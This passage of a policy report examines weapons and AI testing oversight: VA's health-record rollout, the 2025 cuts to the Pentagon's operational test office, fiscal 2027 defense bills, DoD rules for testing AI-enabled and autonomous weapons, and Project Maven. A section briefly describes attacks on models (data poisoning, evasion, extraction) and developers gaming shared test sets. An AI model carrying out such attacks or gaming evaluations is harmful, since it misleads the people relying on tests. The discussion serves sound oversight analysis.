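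It also has to choose when to judge the results. Harm from a lost order can take months to appear. One diabetic patient at Spokane waited 14 months for an appointment. Suppose a hospital loses orders at a steady rate and the harm from each harmful one takes 90 days on average to appear, with the same chance of appearing on any given day. Only about 14 percent of the harm from the orders lost so far would be visible after four weeks, and about 57 percent after six months.

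A department that waits for injuries will therefore either decide too early or leave patients at risk for too long. Lost orders appear much sooner than injuries, and in Spokane they appeared within four days. A better rule would delay the system's launch at the next hospital if more than a stated number of orders fail to arrive, even if no one has been harmed. The rule should also name an official outside the program to decide whether the hospital has passed.

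Starting the system at several hospitals at once makes such a decision harder. VA's program director, Neil Evans, defended starting with four in Michigan as more efficient and a way to share good practice, according to Healthcare Dive. At the same hearing, Harris said that handling problems at several sites together would be risky, and lawmakers worried that staff might overlook some of them. Evans's concern about efficiency was reasonable, since VA would need 170 years to finish at one hospital a year. But VA could have waited longer after the first group without slowing to that pace for the rest.

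VA plans to start using the system at four more medical centers in January 2027 and at 26 over the year. At Spokane, Cerner removed the unlinked locations about eleven months after the first report of lost orders. If the Michigan centers had started with a fault that took as long to fix, it could have reached at least 17 medical centers before it was fixed. Collins has ruled out returning to the old system, saying in November 2026, "I don't have an option."

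## Cutting the Pentagon's operational test office, 2025 to 2026

Unlike VA with its health-record system, the Pentagon had an outside tester, its operational test office. On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. The order did not change the legal powers Congress had given the office since 1983, so its effects can help show how much of a tester's authority comes from the law and how much from people, money and data.

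### The Secretary's order

Hegseth gave the reasons in a two-page memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). An internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder to get the best systems to troops quickly. The office would keep its core legal duties and drop the rest, saving more than $300 million a year. Hegseth did not name any of the redundant functions.

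Under the order, the office's senior executives went on leave immediately, and civilians on loan from the military services returned to their services. Officials had seven days to notify the civilians who were losing their jobs and to end the contracts that supplied the office with outside staff. After 60 days, the office could request contractors again, subject to the Deputy Secretary's review. Hegseth appointed Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, to perform the Director's duties.

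Pentagon spokesman Parnell said the change was partly about placing more trust in the combatant commands, which run military operations, DefenseScoop reported.

Civilian salaries can account for only a little of the claimed $300 million saving. The office lost 59 authorized civilian positions. Even at $250,000 each, these would cost about $15 million a year, or 5 percent of the claimed amount. Most of the rest presumably came from contractors and other spending.

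In a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), critics on the armed services committees asked for the analysis behind the order. They complained that by May 2026 the department had given them neither a justification nor the study of the cuts' effects that Congress had required.

More broadly, they argue that the office saves lives. In an earlier letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025), Warren and Representative Donald Norcross pointed to the armored vehicles that protected troops from roadside bombs in Afghanistan. Testers found faults in the vehicles, and the military improved them. The two lawmakers wrote that more than 2,000 service members survived "as a result". That probably gives the testers too much credit, because the figure comes from an article about former Defense Secretary Robert Gates and seems to describe the vehicles as a whole rather than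 the improvements that followed testing.

### How many people the office lost

News reports and official documents gave different figures for the cut because they counted different groups. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported that the office had 94 staff before the order, including 82 civilians and 12 military members. A defense official called the cut "more than 50%", which fits a fall from 94 people to 45.

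GAO counted authorized civilian positions, which can include vacant ones, and left out military staff. By that count, the office fell from 89 positions to 30, a 66 percent cut. Warren and colleagues started from 126 positions, which would make the cut 76 percent. They attributed the 126 to GAO's audit, but the positions in the audit's table add up to 89. The lawmakers did not explain the larger number, which might include civilians on loan from the military services.

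| Authorized civilian positions | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office had regained 15 positions by January 2026, so the limit of 30 lasted less than eight months. Ten of these went to space and strategic warfare and to cyber assessment. The land area, which had been the largest, regained one, leaving it with barely a quarter of its former positions.

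### A shorter list of programs

The number of programs on the office's oversight list rose from 237 in fiscal 2021 to 265 in fiscal 2024, then fell 35 percent to 173 in fiscal 2025.

Most of that drop seems to have happened in one step. On August 5, 2025, the department told Warren the list had 251 programs. Two days later the office posted a new list, dated July 31, with 94 fewer. (Warren and Norcross's letter gives the number removed as 94 in one place and 99 in another.) Removing 94 leaves 157 programs, fewer than the 173 GAO counted. GAO's count may include classified programs that are not on the public list.

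Before the order, the four warfare areas had 62 positions for about 251 programs, or roughly four programs per position. In June they had 17 positions for the same list, or about 15 programs per position. By January 2026 they had 28 positions for 173 programs, or about six per position. If one person works 46 weeks a year, the time available for each program fell from about eleven weeks to three, then recovered to seven or eight. These rough estimates are averages over authorized positions, some of them administrative, and they leave out military staff, so the real workloads were different. Still, workloads clearly rose, and shortening the list made up for only part of the lost staff.

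The programs removed from the list included the Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, the Army's planned replacement for some of its Black Hawk helicopters. Several missile-warning programs, including satellites and an upgraded radar, were also removed. These could become part of Golden Dome, the planned missile shield for the United States. Warren's office valued the removed programs at at least $74.5 billion.

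GAO reported that several factors contributed to the shorter list. The staff cuts were probably one of them, since the list had stayed between 237 and 266 programs for four years and then shrank about ten weeks after the order. There can also be good reasons to remove a program, such as completed tests or lost funding. In August 2026 lawmakers were still asking the department what criteria it used, how much the staff cuts had mattered, and whether military services or contractors had helped choose the programs.

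Warren and Norcross also cited press reports that the order was retaliation for the office's decision to oversee Golden Dome. They offered no other evidence, and Hegseth's memo does not mention Golden Dome.

The law still requires an approved test plan and a report for a major program that is taken off the list. For a smaller program, removal can mean that the military service buying it also tests it, and nobody outside the service has to approve the plan or assess the result.

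### What the auditors found

GAO studied the reorganization from January to June 2026. It reviewed staffing data and interviewed the office's action officers, who follow individual programs from the first test plan to the final report. The officers said they had taken on more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. For example, a radar specialist might now have to judge whether a submarine test was realistic.

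They also thought the cuts raised the risk that troops would receive weapons with what GAO called "undocumented operational shortfalls". Having fewer testers makes a commander less likely to know what a weapon can't do, though it doesn't make the weapon itself worse. For example, a crew that knows its jammer fails against one type of radar can plan a different route.

Besides expertise, the cuts affected the office's access to data and secure rooms. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center, managed the office's raw test data under contract. When the department stopped that work, the office's access to the data was impaired for about two months, close to the 60 days Hegseth had told it to wait before asking for contractors again. The office also lost secure rooms, which made classified programs harder to oversee.

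The department also replaced the office's deputy directors with action officers a level below them. The deputy directors had been members of the Senior Executive Service, the government's top civilian grade, which put them on more equal terms with the generals and admirals responsible for weapon programs, and they provided continuity when administrations changed. A military program office may find it easier to ignore a more junior civilian in a dispute over whether a test is realistic enough.

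GAO credited the changes with streamlining some processes, though its summary does not identify those processes. The office created a Technical Director position and combined space and strategic weapons in one area. Combining them could be an improvement, because many missile-warning systems now depend on satellites.

The action officers had a reason to describe their office as overworked, but the counts of positions and programs and the two-month disruption do not depend on their opinions. GAO did not show that any weapon reached troops with a fault that the old office would have caught, and a year is too short for that kind of evidence. By June 2026 the office was analyzing its workload in response to questions from Congress, more than a year after the department had decided how many people the office needed.

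The cuts may matter most for middle-tier programs, which use a faster purchasing route. The office oversaw only 15 of about 110 such programs. Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. Action officers told GAO that the military services could use this route to avoid certain operational and live-fire tests.

### Whether testing delays programs

Major weapons take around 12 years to deliver a first capability, so speed is a serious reason for reform. The order would shorten that time if tests, or the office's oversight of them, accounted for much of it.

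A test can delay a program because it takes time to run or because it reveals a fault that takes time to fix. Suppose a six-month test of a new radar reveals a fault that needs 18 months of repairs. Without the test, troops would have the radar two years earlier, but with the fault. They might find it in combat, and engineers would then have to repair radars already in the field. Running the test accounts for six months of the delay, and repairing the fault accounts for the other 18.

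In 2011 the Pentagon's operational and developmental test offices tried to separate these causes by reviewing 67 major programs that had suffered significant delays or exceeded legal limits on cost growth. In 56 programs (84 percent), the system had performed poorly in developmental or operational tests. Problems with conducting the tests, such as a shortage of range time or faulty instruments, had contributed to the delay in only 8 (12 percent). Some programs had several causes, including trouble with manufacturing, software or management.

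Both offices had an obvious interest in clearing testers of blame. They also looked only at programs already in trouble, so they could not measure how often testing had slowed other programs. And if a program's original schedule included a year of tests, that year did not count as a delay, even though troops still had to wait through it.

GAO, which had less at stake, examined the office's oversight in 2015. It too found few significant disputes between the office and the military services, and only limited increases in cost and schedule. More recently, GAO found that managers' optimism explains delays better than testing does.

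Lockheed kept delivering F-35s quickly while testing dragged on during a long wait for a simulator. The wait delayed knowledge about the aircraft much more than it delayed deliveries. The Sergeant York better supports the Pentagon's argument, since officials named extra operational testing as one reason that program fell behind.

Some of the office's requests may not have been worth the time they took. An action officer might demand a fourth trial when three would do, or ask for data that a service had already supplied in another form. Removing such requests could save some programs weeks or months. To identify them, the department would have needed to compare the time each review took with the faults it exposed, and it has not published such a comparison.

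Cutting the staff could slow some programs down, because major programs still need the Director's approval of their test plans. If an officer can review ten plans a year and receives twelve, the backlog grows by two each year. The office can then keep programs waiting or review plans more quickly, which would make its approval a less reliable sign that a plan is sound.

To speed up the process, GAO proposed involving testers earlier and testing in smaller rounds, which takes more of the testers' time at the start. The department had carried out none of the audit's 13 recommendations by August 2026, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office.

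### The elements of independence

A test office can be independent in one respect and dependent in another. The order affected some elements much more than others:

| Element | Position in law | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | The Secretary requests it and Congress decides | Cut by almost 80 percent |
| Hiring | The Director has some say over staffing needs | The Secretary set the number of staff |
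| Access to data | The Director may see any records the work requires | Disrupted for about two months |
| Approval of test plans | Required for major programs | Still required, with fewer people to review plans |
| Reporting to Congress | Direct | Still direct |
| Publication | Congress must get an unclassified version | Annual reports removed from the office's website |
| Power to stop | Only by withholding approval of a test plan | Unchanged |

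The office kept its power to approve test plans and its direct reporting because Congress had written both into law in terms that are easy to check. Its budget and hiring fared much worse, and its other powers depend on them. The Director can legally reject a bad plan, but still needs staff with the time to read it and the expertise to see what is wrong.

The Director kept the legal right to the records, but access was vulnerable because a contractor held them and the department had stopped paying the contractor. GAO asked whether Congress should help the department build its own data repository, and whether the Director has enough authority over staffing and the rank of the office's leaders.

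Section 904 of the December 2025 defense law requires the Secretary to request enough money for the Director to carry out the office's duties, and to provide for contracts with research centers such as the one that held the test data. The department's next budget request nevertheless cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Secretary can argue that the smaller sum is enough, because Congress set no minimum for funding or staff. A required staffing ratio, such as one qualified reviewer for every five programs, would be cruder but easier to enforce.

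By July 31, 2026, the office's past annual reports were also gone from its website. Outsiders could learn from those reports how many versions an F-35 update had needed and when a weapon had failed its tests. Lawmakers argued that Congress had always intended the public to have the reports, though the law does not require publication. Members of Congress are still entitled to an unclassified version and can question officials about it, but journalists, researchers and allied governments considering buying the same weapons lose their most convenient source of this information.

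### The fiscal 2027 defense bills

Congress writes most of its rules for the Pentagon into an annual defense authorization bill. The House passed its fiscal 2027 version 216 to 212 on July 22, 2026. In the Senate, a vote to bring the Armed Services Committee's version to the floor failed 50 to 46. As of September 18, according to POGO (2026), the two chambers were about to begin negotiating a final text, so the provisions described here were still proposals.

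The Senate committee's bill would expand the office's job by requiring it to ensure that autonomous weapons and military AI function as expected "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries" and are robust enough to minimize failures. Because an adaptive adversary changes tactics after seeing what the system does, testers would need an opposing team that could adjust between trials, which takes more time and skill than running fixed scenarios. The committee did not state how many failures would be acceptable.

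The bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses, which could help testers a good deal. For example, if a drone twice turned toward a friendly vehicle and an operator stopped it both times before anyone was hurt, the next test should include that situation. The committee based much of its text on a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. A draft from the Office of Senator Coons (2026) calls for routine testing of both prototypes and deployed systems throughout their lives, so testing would no longer end at approval.

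Other sections of Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) deal with the lighter routes to fielding. The bill's table of contents lists changes to the alternative test pathway that Congress created in December 2025, and a limit on some funds until the department reports on the software pathway and revises its implementation.

A House Armed Services subcommittee text would create a central inventory of test facilities, including those of universities and companies, and authorize regional test centers. This would address the shortage of ranges and equipment that delayed some of the programs in the 2011 review, and would not weaken oversight. A House amendment would update Pentagon policy to cover AI that recommends targets or otherwise influences decisions about force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. Such software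 can contribute to a mistaken attack even if a person gives the order to fire.

The Senate committee's plan for a robotics command could have the opposite effect. The command would train forces, write doctrine and employ robotic and autonomous systems. It would also have "special test and evaluation authorities" and limited power to buy equipment, according to DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026). PolicyRisk's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, an online summary of the bill, describes the commander as the main operational test authority for such systems, able to sign contracts of up to $20 million for prototypes and test equipment.

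A committee official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the command would provide guardrails as well as authority to experiment and buy directly from the market. This makes some sense, because small drones change quickly and a commander who must send them into battle has better reasons than their manufacturer to want an honest test. The Air & Space Forces Association objected in *AFA Opposes Proposed Robotic and Autonomous Command* (2026) that a separate command would greatly complicate how all the services develop, buy and use unmanned systems.

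The arrangement also raises the conflict of interest that worried senators in 1983. A commander who has chosen a drone, bought the first batch and written the doctrine for it has strong reasons to want it to pass. The two parts of the bill could still be compatible if the commander ran the tests while the operational test office approved the plans and reported separately to Congress, much as it does with the military services' own testers. The Director would need staff to send to the trials, and in January 2026 the office had six civilian positions for everything that flies.

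## What the written rules require of an AI system before use

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets rules for how the military services run operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and it binds every part of the department. The operational test office issued the manual, which took effect on December 9, 2024, less than six months before Hegseth cut the office's staff.

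The manual still appears to be in force. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Issuances*, included it in July 2026 and showed no changes. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, which runs to April 2026, lists no revision of the instruction the manual is based on.

The manual cannot override a statute, though, so a service using the alternative test pathway that Congress created in December 2025 can test a program without anyone outside the service agreeing to the plan.

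The manual covers systems bought by any route, including secret programs. It focuses on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples labeled with the right answer, such as photographs marked "truck" or "ambulance." It does not apply to generative AI, which produces text or images, or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The office planned to add these once it had mature procedures for testing them.

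That caution is understandable, since a poor test procedure can give officials false confidence. But the department is now in a hurry to adopt generative models, and many systems will combine both kinds of model. For example, one model might find vehicles in drone video and a language model might then summarize the results for the commander. The manual covers only the first model, but the second might turn "possible truck" into "truck." Testers could still catch the mistake, because they must evaluate how a model interacts with the rest of the system. The manual also tells them to plan for hallucinations, the false statements that generative models produce.

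### Data that developers never see

A program must document four sets of data:

| Set of data | Purpose | Available to developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teach the model | Yes |
| Validation | Check its learning and adjust its settings | Yes |
| Test | Measure what the finished model can and can't do | Yes, shared with testers |
| Independent test | Judge how it will perform in operations | No |

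Sharing the ordinary test set lets developers and testers measure a model in the same way, but it also lets developers pick the version that scores best on it by chance. Suppose a company trains 20 versions of a detector, each of which classifies 90 percent of images correctly in the long run, and tests them all on a shared set of 400 images. Chance alone would give the scores a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. If the versions made independent errors, the best of the 20 would score about 93 percent on average, then about 90 percent on new images. Real versions share many errors, so the effect would usually be smaller, but it always biases the winning score upward.

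The independent set removes this advantage. It must share no examples with the other three and must represent real operations. It must also include some examples unlike the training data and allow for faulty inputs, such as an image from a damaged camera. Testers are supposed to enlarge it over time. The program manager and the testers together appoint a "trusted agent" who helps maintain the test data.

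Program managers must also give testers access to the training data and technical details of the model. A company that considers these its most valuable secrets may refuse, so the manual tells testers to help the program manager write access into the contract. If the contract leaves it out, testers will have trouble showing that the independent images are new to the model.

### Testing the model, its users and its defenses

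Testers can examine the model by itself, for example by measuring its accuracy and stability. The manual lists what this testing "may include," whereas its sections on data and on the complete system use "must." It also warns that developers can train twice on the same data and get two different models, so test results for one may not apply to the other.

A test strategy must include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. Accuracy is the share of all classifications that are correct, precision is the share of alarms that are real, and recall is the share of real targets that the model finds. In the earlier Patriot calculation, software that mistook one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile would have 99.9 percent accuracy and 100 percent recall, but only 18 percent precision. A program manager could truthfully report the first two figures even if the system were dangerous.

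Testers must then put the model into the complete system and give that system to users. They must evaluate whether users can predict what the system will do, interpret its decisions, and notice and react when it behaves unexpectedly. According to Hawley, Army evaluators never tested that last ability in Patriot crews before 2003. Testers also have to consider what happens when engineers shrink or convert a model to run on different equipment. For example, a detector that works on a laboratory server may lose accuracy on a drone's small computer.

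The manual extends live-fire testing, which began with shooting at vehicles, to attacks on the model. Testers must include data poisoning, in which an enemy corrupts the data used to train or test a model; evasion, in which an enemy deceives a finished model, perhaps with paint or netting; and interrogation and extraction, which are ways of getting information out of a system. Such tests need specialists who can think like attackers, known as red teams. The December 2025 defense law bars the Secretary from eliminating certain red teams that support operational tests unless Congress receives a certification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

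### Retesting after fielding

Before fielding an AI system, program managers must have a plan that states what will trigger a new operational test afterward, which measures testers will check again, and how the program will detect changes in the system or its surroundings. Testers must help detect data drift, which occurs when a model's inputs gradually stop resembling its training data. They must also support ways to switch the system off or return it to an earlier version.

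The test plan has to identify the regression testing that follows if developers retrain the model. This makes testers more likely to notice a loss like the missed ambulances in the earlier example, but the manual does not state how large a loss is unacceptable. The program manager also writes the triggers for retesting, so a manager in a hurry could write them so that few changes require it.

### No pass mark

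The manual refers to "required performance metrics" that officials define when they write the system's requirements, but it does not give a score that a system must reach. It also calls for testers to set criteria for judging whether the test itself is adequate, such as how closely the test data match real operations and how far they differ from the training data.

The manual could have required every program to state its own minimum result and level of confidence before testing began. The testers of the military's health-record system did something close to this when they set a pass rate for each task. A single minimum for all military AI would make little sense, because an error rate of one in 50 may be acceptable for sorting spare parts but terrible for choosing targets.

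Each service's test agency runs the tests and evaluates the results. The Director approves exceptions for systems on the operational test office's oversight list. The manual does not specify who approves exceptions for other systems.

### The guidebooks

In February 2025, the Pentagon's developmental testers, who work under a different official, published the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*, which offers "consensus-based guidance" to government test teams. A guidebook on autonomous systems followed that September. Guidebooks are not binding, so a program manager needs no waiver to ignore one unless a contract or an approved test plan requires its methods.

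The AI guidebook explains more about methods than the manual does. It treats comprehensive testing as impractical for many AI components because small changes in the input can change the output, some models are too complex to inspect, and developers revise them quickly. It recommends involving testers from the start, as GAO has urged for weapons in general, and supplementing physical tests with formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about how a system can behave. For instance, an engineer might prove that a drone's controller can never command a turn too sharp for the wings to withstand, whatever the learned model outputs.

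Test teams should also check that requirements can be tested in practice, not just in principle. "Finds vehicles reliably in bad weather" is too vague to test. "Finds 85 percent of trucks at two kilometers in heavy rain" is testable in principle, but if the test range gets heavy rain only three days a year, testers can't gather enough evidence before the deadline. Testers who read the requirement early can ask for a different range or a validated simulator.

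Like the manual, the guidebook's first edition leaves testing of generative AI for later. It also excludes software that follows rules written by people, on the grounds that ordinary software testing can handle it. That would exclude the Patriot's software, although the guidebook's advice to study how far users trust a machine would have been relevant to its crews.

### Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons

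The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets the strictest requirements before use, but it applies only to weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though software may find them, rank them and suggest when to fire.

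Both kinds must go through realistic developmental and operational tests, whichever purchasing route the program takes and whether or not the operational test office oversees it. The directive also counts a prototype as fielded once troops have it for operational use. These rules formally close the gap that the faster routes leave open, but the service that wants the weapon may be the one testing it.

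The tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work against an enemy who adapts, stay within the area and time its commander intended, and rarely attack the wrong target. The directive defines success as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives," but does not specify those levels. It does assign the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to oversee research priorities that include setting minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, so numerical thresholds were evidently thought possible.

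After the initial operational test, the services must test further changes to make sure that critical safety features still work. The Director can order more tests if an update adds a new operating state or changes how the weapon moves between states. For example, a drone might have four states: search, track, attack and return. If an update removes the wait for an operator between track and attack, the Director could require a new test of the whole weapon. A retrained model is harder to catch this way, because the drone might keep the same states and the same rules for moving between them but mistake more tractors for tanks.

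### The senior review

Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the research chief for the first review and the acquisition chief for the second. Any one of the three can stop the weapon. The statute on full-rate production, by contrast, lets officials go ahead after a bad test report.

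The Director of the operational test office isn't one of the three reviewers, though the office has a representative on the working group that advises them. Before fielding, the reviewers must verify that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," that operators have adequate training, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. They must also check that tests assessed the weapon's performance in realistic conditions, with rigor that matches the harm a mistake could do, but they don't have to check that the weapon reached a stated result.

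Many weapons don't need this review. Semi-autonomous weapons and some non-lethal ones are exempt. Weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles and drones against objects such as incoming missiles are also exempt if an operator supervises them. A Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably qualify, even though Patriots shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Exempt weapons must still meet the testing requirements, and programs have to document why they are exempt. Commanders need approval to use an exempt weapon in ways the exemption doesn't cover.

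A weapon that has passed review needs a new one if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures make it "substantially differ" from the approved version. The directive does not define "substantially differ". One retraining is unlikely to trigger a new review, but twenty small ones could produce a very different weapon even if no single update seemed substantial.

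In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review, but the waiver clause does not cover the testing requirements, which are in a separate section. Since December 2025, the department has had to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days, giving the reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). An earlier law requires annual reports to Congress through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

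The public has much less information about these reviews. In 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson would not discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Three years later, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as largely unwilling to share information. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the reviewers have ever rejected a weapon. Michael Horowitz, the official who led the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023).

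### The update due in September 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Secretary to update the directive within 90 days of June 5 (by September 3) and to review it every year. News outlets do not appear to have reported a new version by early December. The department might have issued one quietly, but a 2023 law requires it to brief the defense committees within 30 days of any change, so members of Congress should know if it did.

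Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rapid update could put American and allied troops at risk, and asked how the department would limit the danger if it shortened testing. The President's order calls for rigorous testing, so a faster process need not be weaker. An annual review could help, since the directive had gone more than three years without revision while the technology changed quickly.

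The directive applies only to weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right, even though it fires nothing itself. That would bring more targeting software under the testing rules, though software that leaves the choice of target to a person could still avoid the senior review.

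### A common assessment by 2028

Congress ordered a broader framework in section 1533 of the December 2025 defense law. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer leads a team that must write standards for performance, testing, documentation, security and ethics. The team must also create a process for approving uses of AI models and decide how thorough an assessment each model needs, based on the risk of its final use.

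The department had until June 1, 2026, to set up the team, and there seems to have been no public announcement that it did. It must brief Congress within 30 days of each major milestone but is not required to inform the public. The framework is due by June 1, 2027, and the department must assess its major AI systems by January 1, 2028. The team disbands at the end of 2030.

Those deadlines are slow for this technology. If a supplier replaces its model every six months, a system that was on its first version when the law passed could be on its fifth by the assessment deadline. The F-35's simulator trials had the same problem. Under its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon aims to field new frontier models within 30 days of release. Officials could keep up if the framework specified tests they can repeat quickly on each version, but not with a single assessment in 2027.

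Basumallik and colleagues note that Congress set no minimum performance. They think this is partly justified, because a number written into law could soon be out of date and is hard to change. They are more worried about the definition of a major system, which requires at least 500 users a year in the department and excludes systems used only for research or testing. A chatbot that helps 100,000 employees book travel would count, but a program that helps 40 analysts choose bombing targets would not, even though a mistake could kill people. The law leaves it unclear how far the framework will apply to smaller systems. The team could still include them, and has good reason to because it must consider risk.

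The deadline for assessments also covers systems already in use, where the assessment will check the earlier decision to use them. The process for approving new uses could block a use before it begins, depending on whom the team allows to refuse approval.

### Civilian agencies and the British ministry

Outside national security, the main rule is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A model that helps a VA doctor diagnose cancer would qualify, but one that sorts the hospital's mail would not.

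Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it in a way that reflects the results expected in real use and plan how to reduce the risks. If a supplier won't share its model or data, the agency can send the service questions and check the answers. This demands less than the Pentagon's manual does, but it suits commercial services better. The agency must also write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, benefits, data and possible harms, and someone who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. After that, the agency must monitor the system, train its operators and give people a way to appeal.

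Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to adopt these practices, and they are supposed to stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular use by finding in writing that following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to the budget office. But chief AI officers are also responsible for promoting AI in their agencies, a conflict of interest much like the one that led Congress to create the operational test office.

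Britain's Ministry of Defence published its AI directive, JSP 936, in November 2024. It covers AI in both weapons and office software, which the United States divides among several documents. Senior officers in each part of the ministry are responsible for its use of AI, and riskier projects need approval at a higher level. Basing approval on risk avoids one weakness of the American rules. Software that recommends targets to a person can be exempt from the Pentagon's senior review because it is only semi-autonomous, and from section 1533 because it has too few users. Under JSP 936, an official would first consider how much harm the software could do.

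### What each rule leaves to local judgment

None of the binding rules sets a minimum score for an AI system, and they leave other important decisions to the people closest to each program:

| Rule | Who judges the system | Who can waive the rule | Left to local judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual 5000.101 | The services' test agencies | The Director, for programs on the oversight list | The required score and what triggers a retest |
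| AI and autonomy guidebooks | Government test teams | No waiver needed | Whether to follow the advice |
| Directive 3000.09 | Testers, then three senior officials for some autonomous weapons | The Deputy Secretary, for the senior review only | The acceptable rate of mistaken attacks and which updates are "substantial" |
| Section 1533 | To be settled in the framework | To be settled in the framework | Performance standards, levels of risk and the treatment of systems with under 500 users |
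| M-25-21 | The agency using the system | The agency's chief AI officer | Which uses are high-impact and what test result is good enough |
| JSP 936 | Project teams and officials, at a level that depends on risk | Senior officials in the ministry | The level of risk and the performance required |

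## Project Maven: fielding an AI targeting system by repeated updates

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017, according to Sandboxx News' *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. That was more than seven years before the operational test office issued its manual on testing AI. Maven began as software that picked out objects in drone video. By September 2026, more than 100,000 people were using the targeting platform that grew out of it, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). American forces had by then used the platform in a war with Iran.

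### From drone video to a targeting platform

American drones in Iraq and Afghanistan recorded more video than analysts could watch, and satellites added to the backlog. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites a 2022 estimate by an executive at Maxar, a commercial satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Maven, later said that analysts had spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it.

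Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested against military AI work. Palantir, a data analysis company, took over as the main industry partner and became the lead software contractor for the Maven Smart System, a platform that combines many kinds of data on one map. The name "Maven" covers the whole program, including the image-recognition models that feed the platform.

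In 2022 the Pentagon divided the work. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and aerial images, produced the image models. The chief digital and AI officer's organization paid for the platform's licenses and managed its text functions. On March 9, 2026, ten days into the war, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg gave that organization full oversight of the platform. He also ordered that Maven, which the military was already using in combat, become a permanent program of record, meaning a formally approved program with its own place in the budget.

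### From a yellow box to a strike

CSIS describes the steps in Maven's targeting process, based on Pentagon demonstrations and Palantir's documents. An image model examines drone or satellite footage and draws a yellow box around anything that looks like a potential target, and an analyst checks the label. The platform then shows the object on a map with other intelligence, friendly forces and nearby civilians. In 2024, Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, fed its version of the platform from 179 data sources.

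If a user selects the object as a target, an algorithm ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could attack it, taking account of distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the strike from the same screen and watch the result.

Language models can look for patterns across thousands of detections, answer an analyst's questions and suggest courses of action. Maven used Anthropic's Claude for this during the Iran war. A language model can make a mistake even when every label is right, such as interpreting a line of farm trucks as a supply convoy, and an analyst who checks only the labels would not catch it.

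Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, RTÉ reported. But a commander approving a strike depends on the analyst who confirmed the label and on whoever supplied the other data on the map. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigor, partly because analysts can validate labels quickly. That is true only if analysts still notice wrong labels at that speed, which Patriot crews had trouble doing in 2003.

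### What the exercises measured

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in the Scarlet Dragon exercises. CSIS quotes an assessment of the 2023–2024 exercises, which found that about 20 people could match a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Some of that hundredfold reduction in staff probably came from two decades of improvements in computers and networks rather than from AI. An anonymous NGA official told the journalist Katrina Manson that image recognition had made targeting ten times faster, and that language models had added a fivefold gain.

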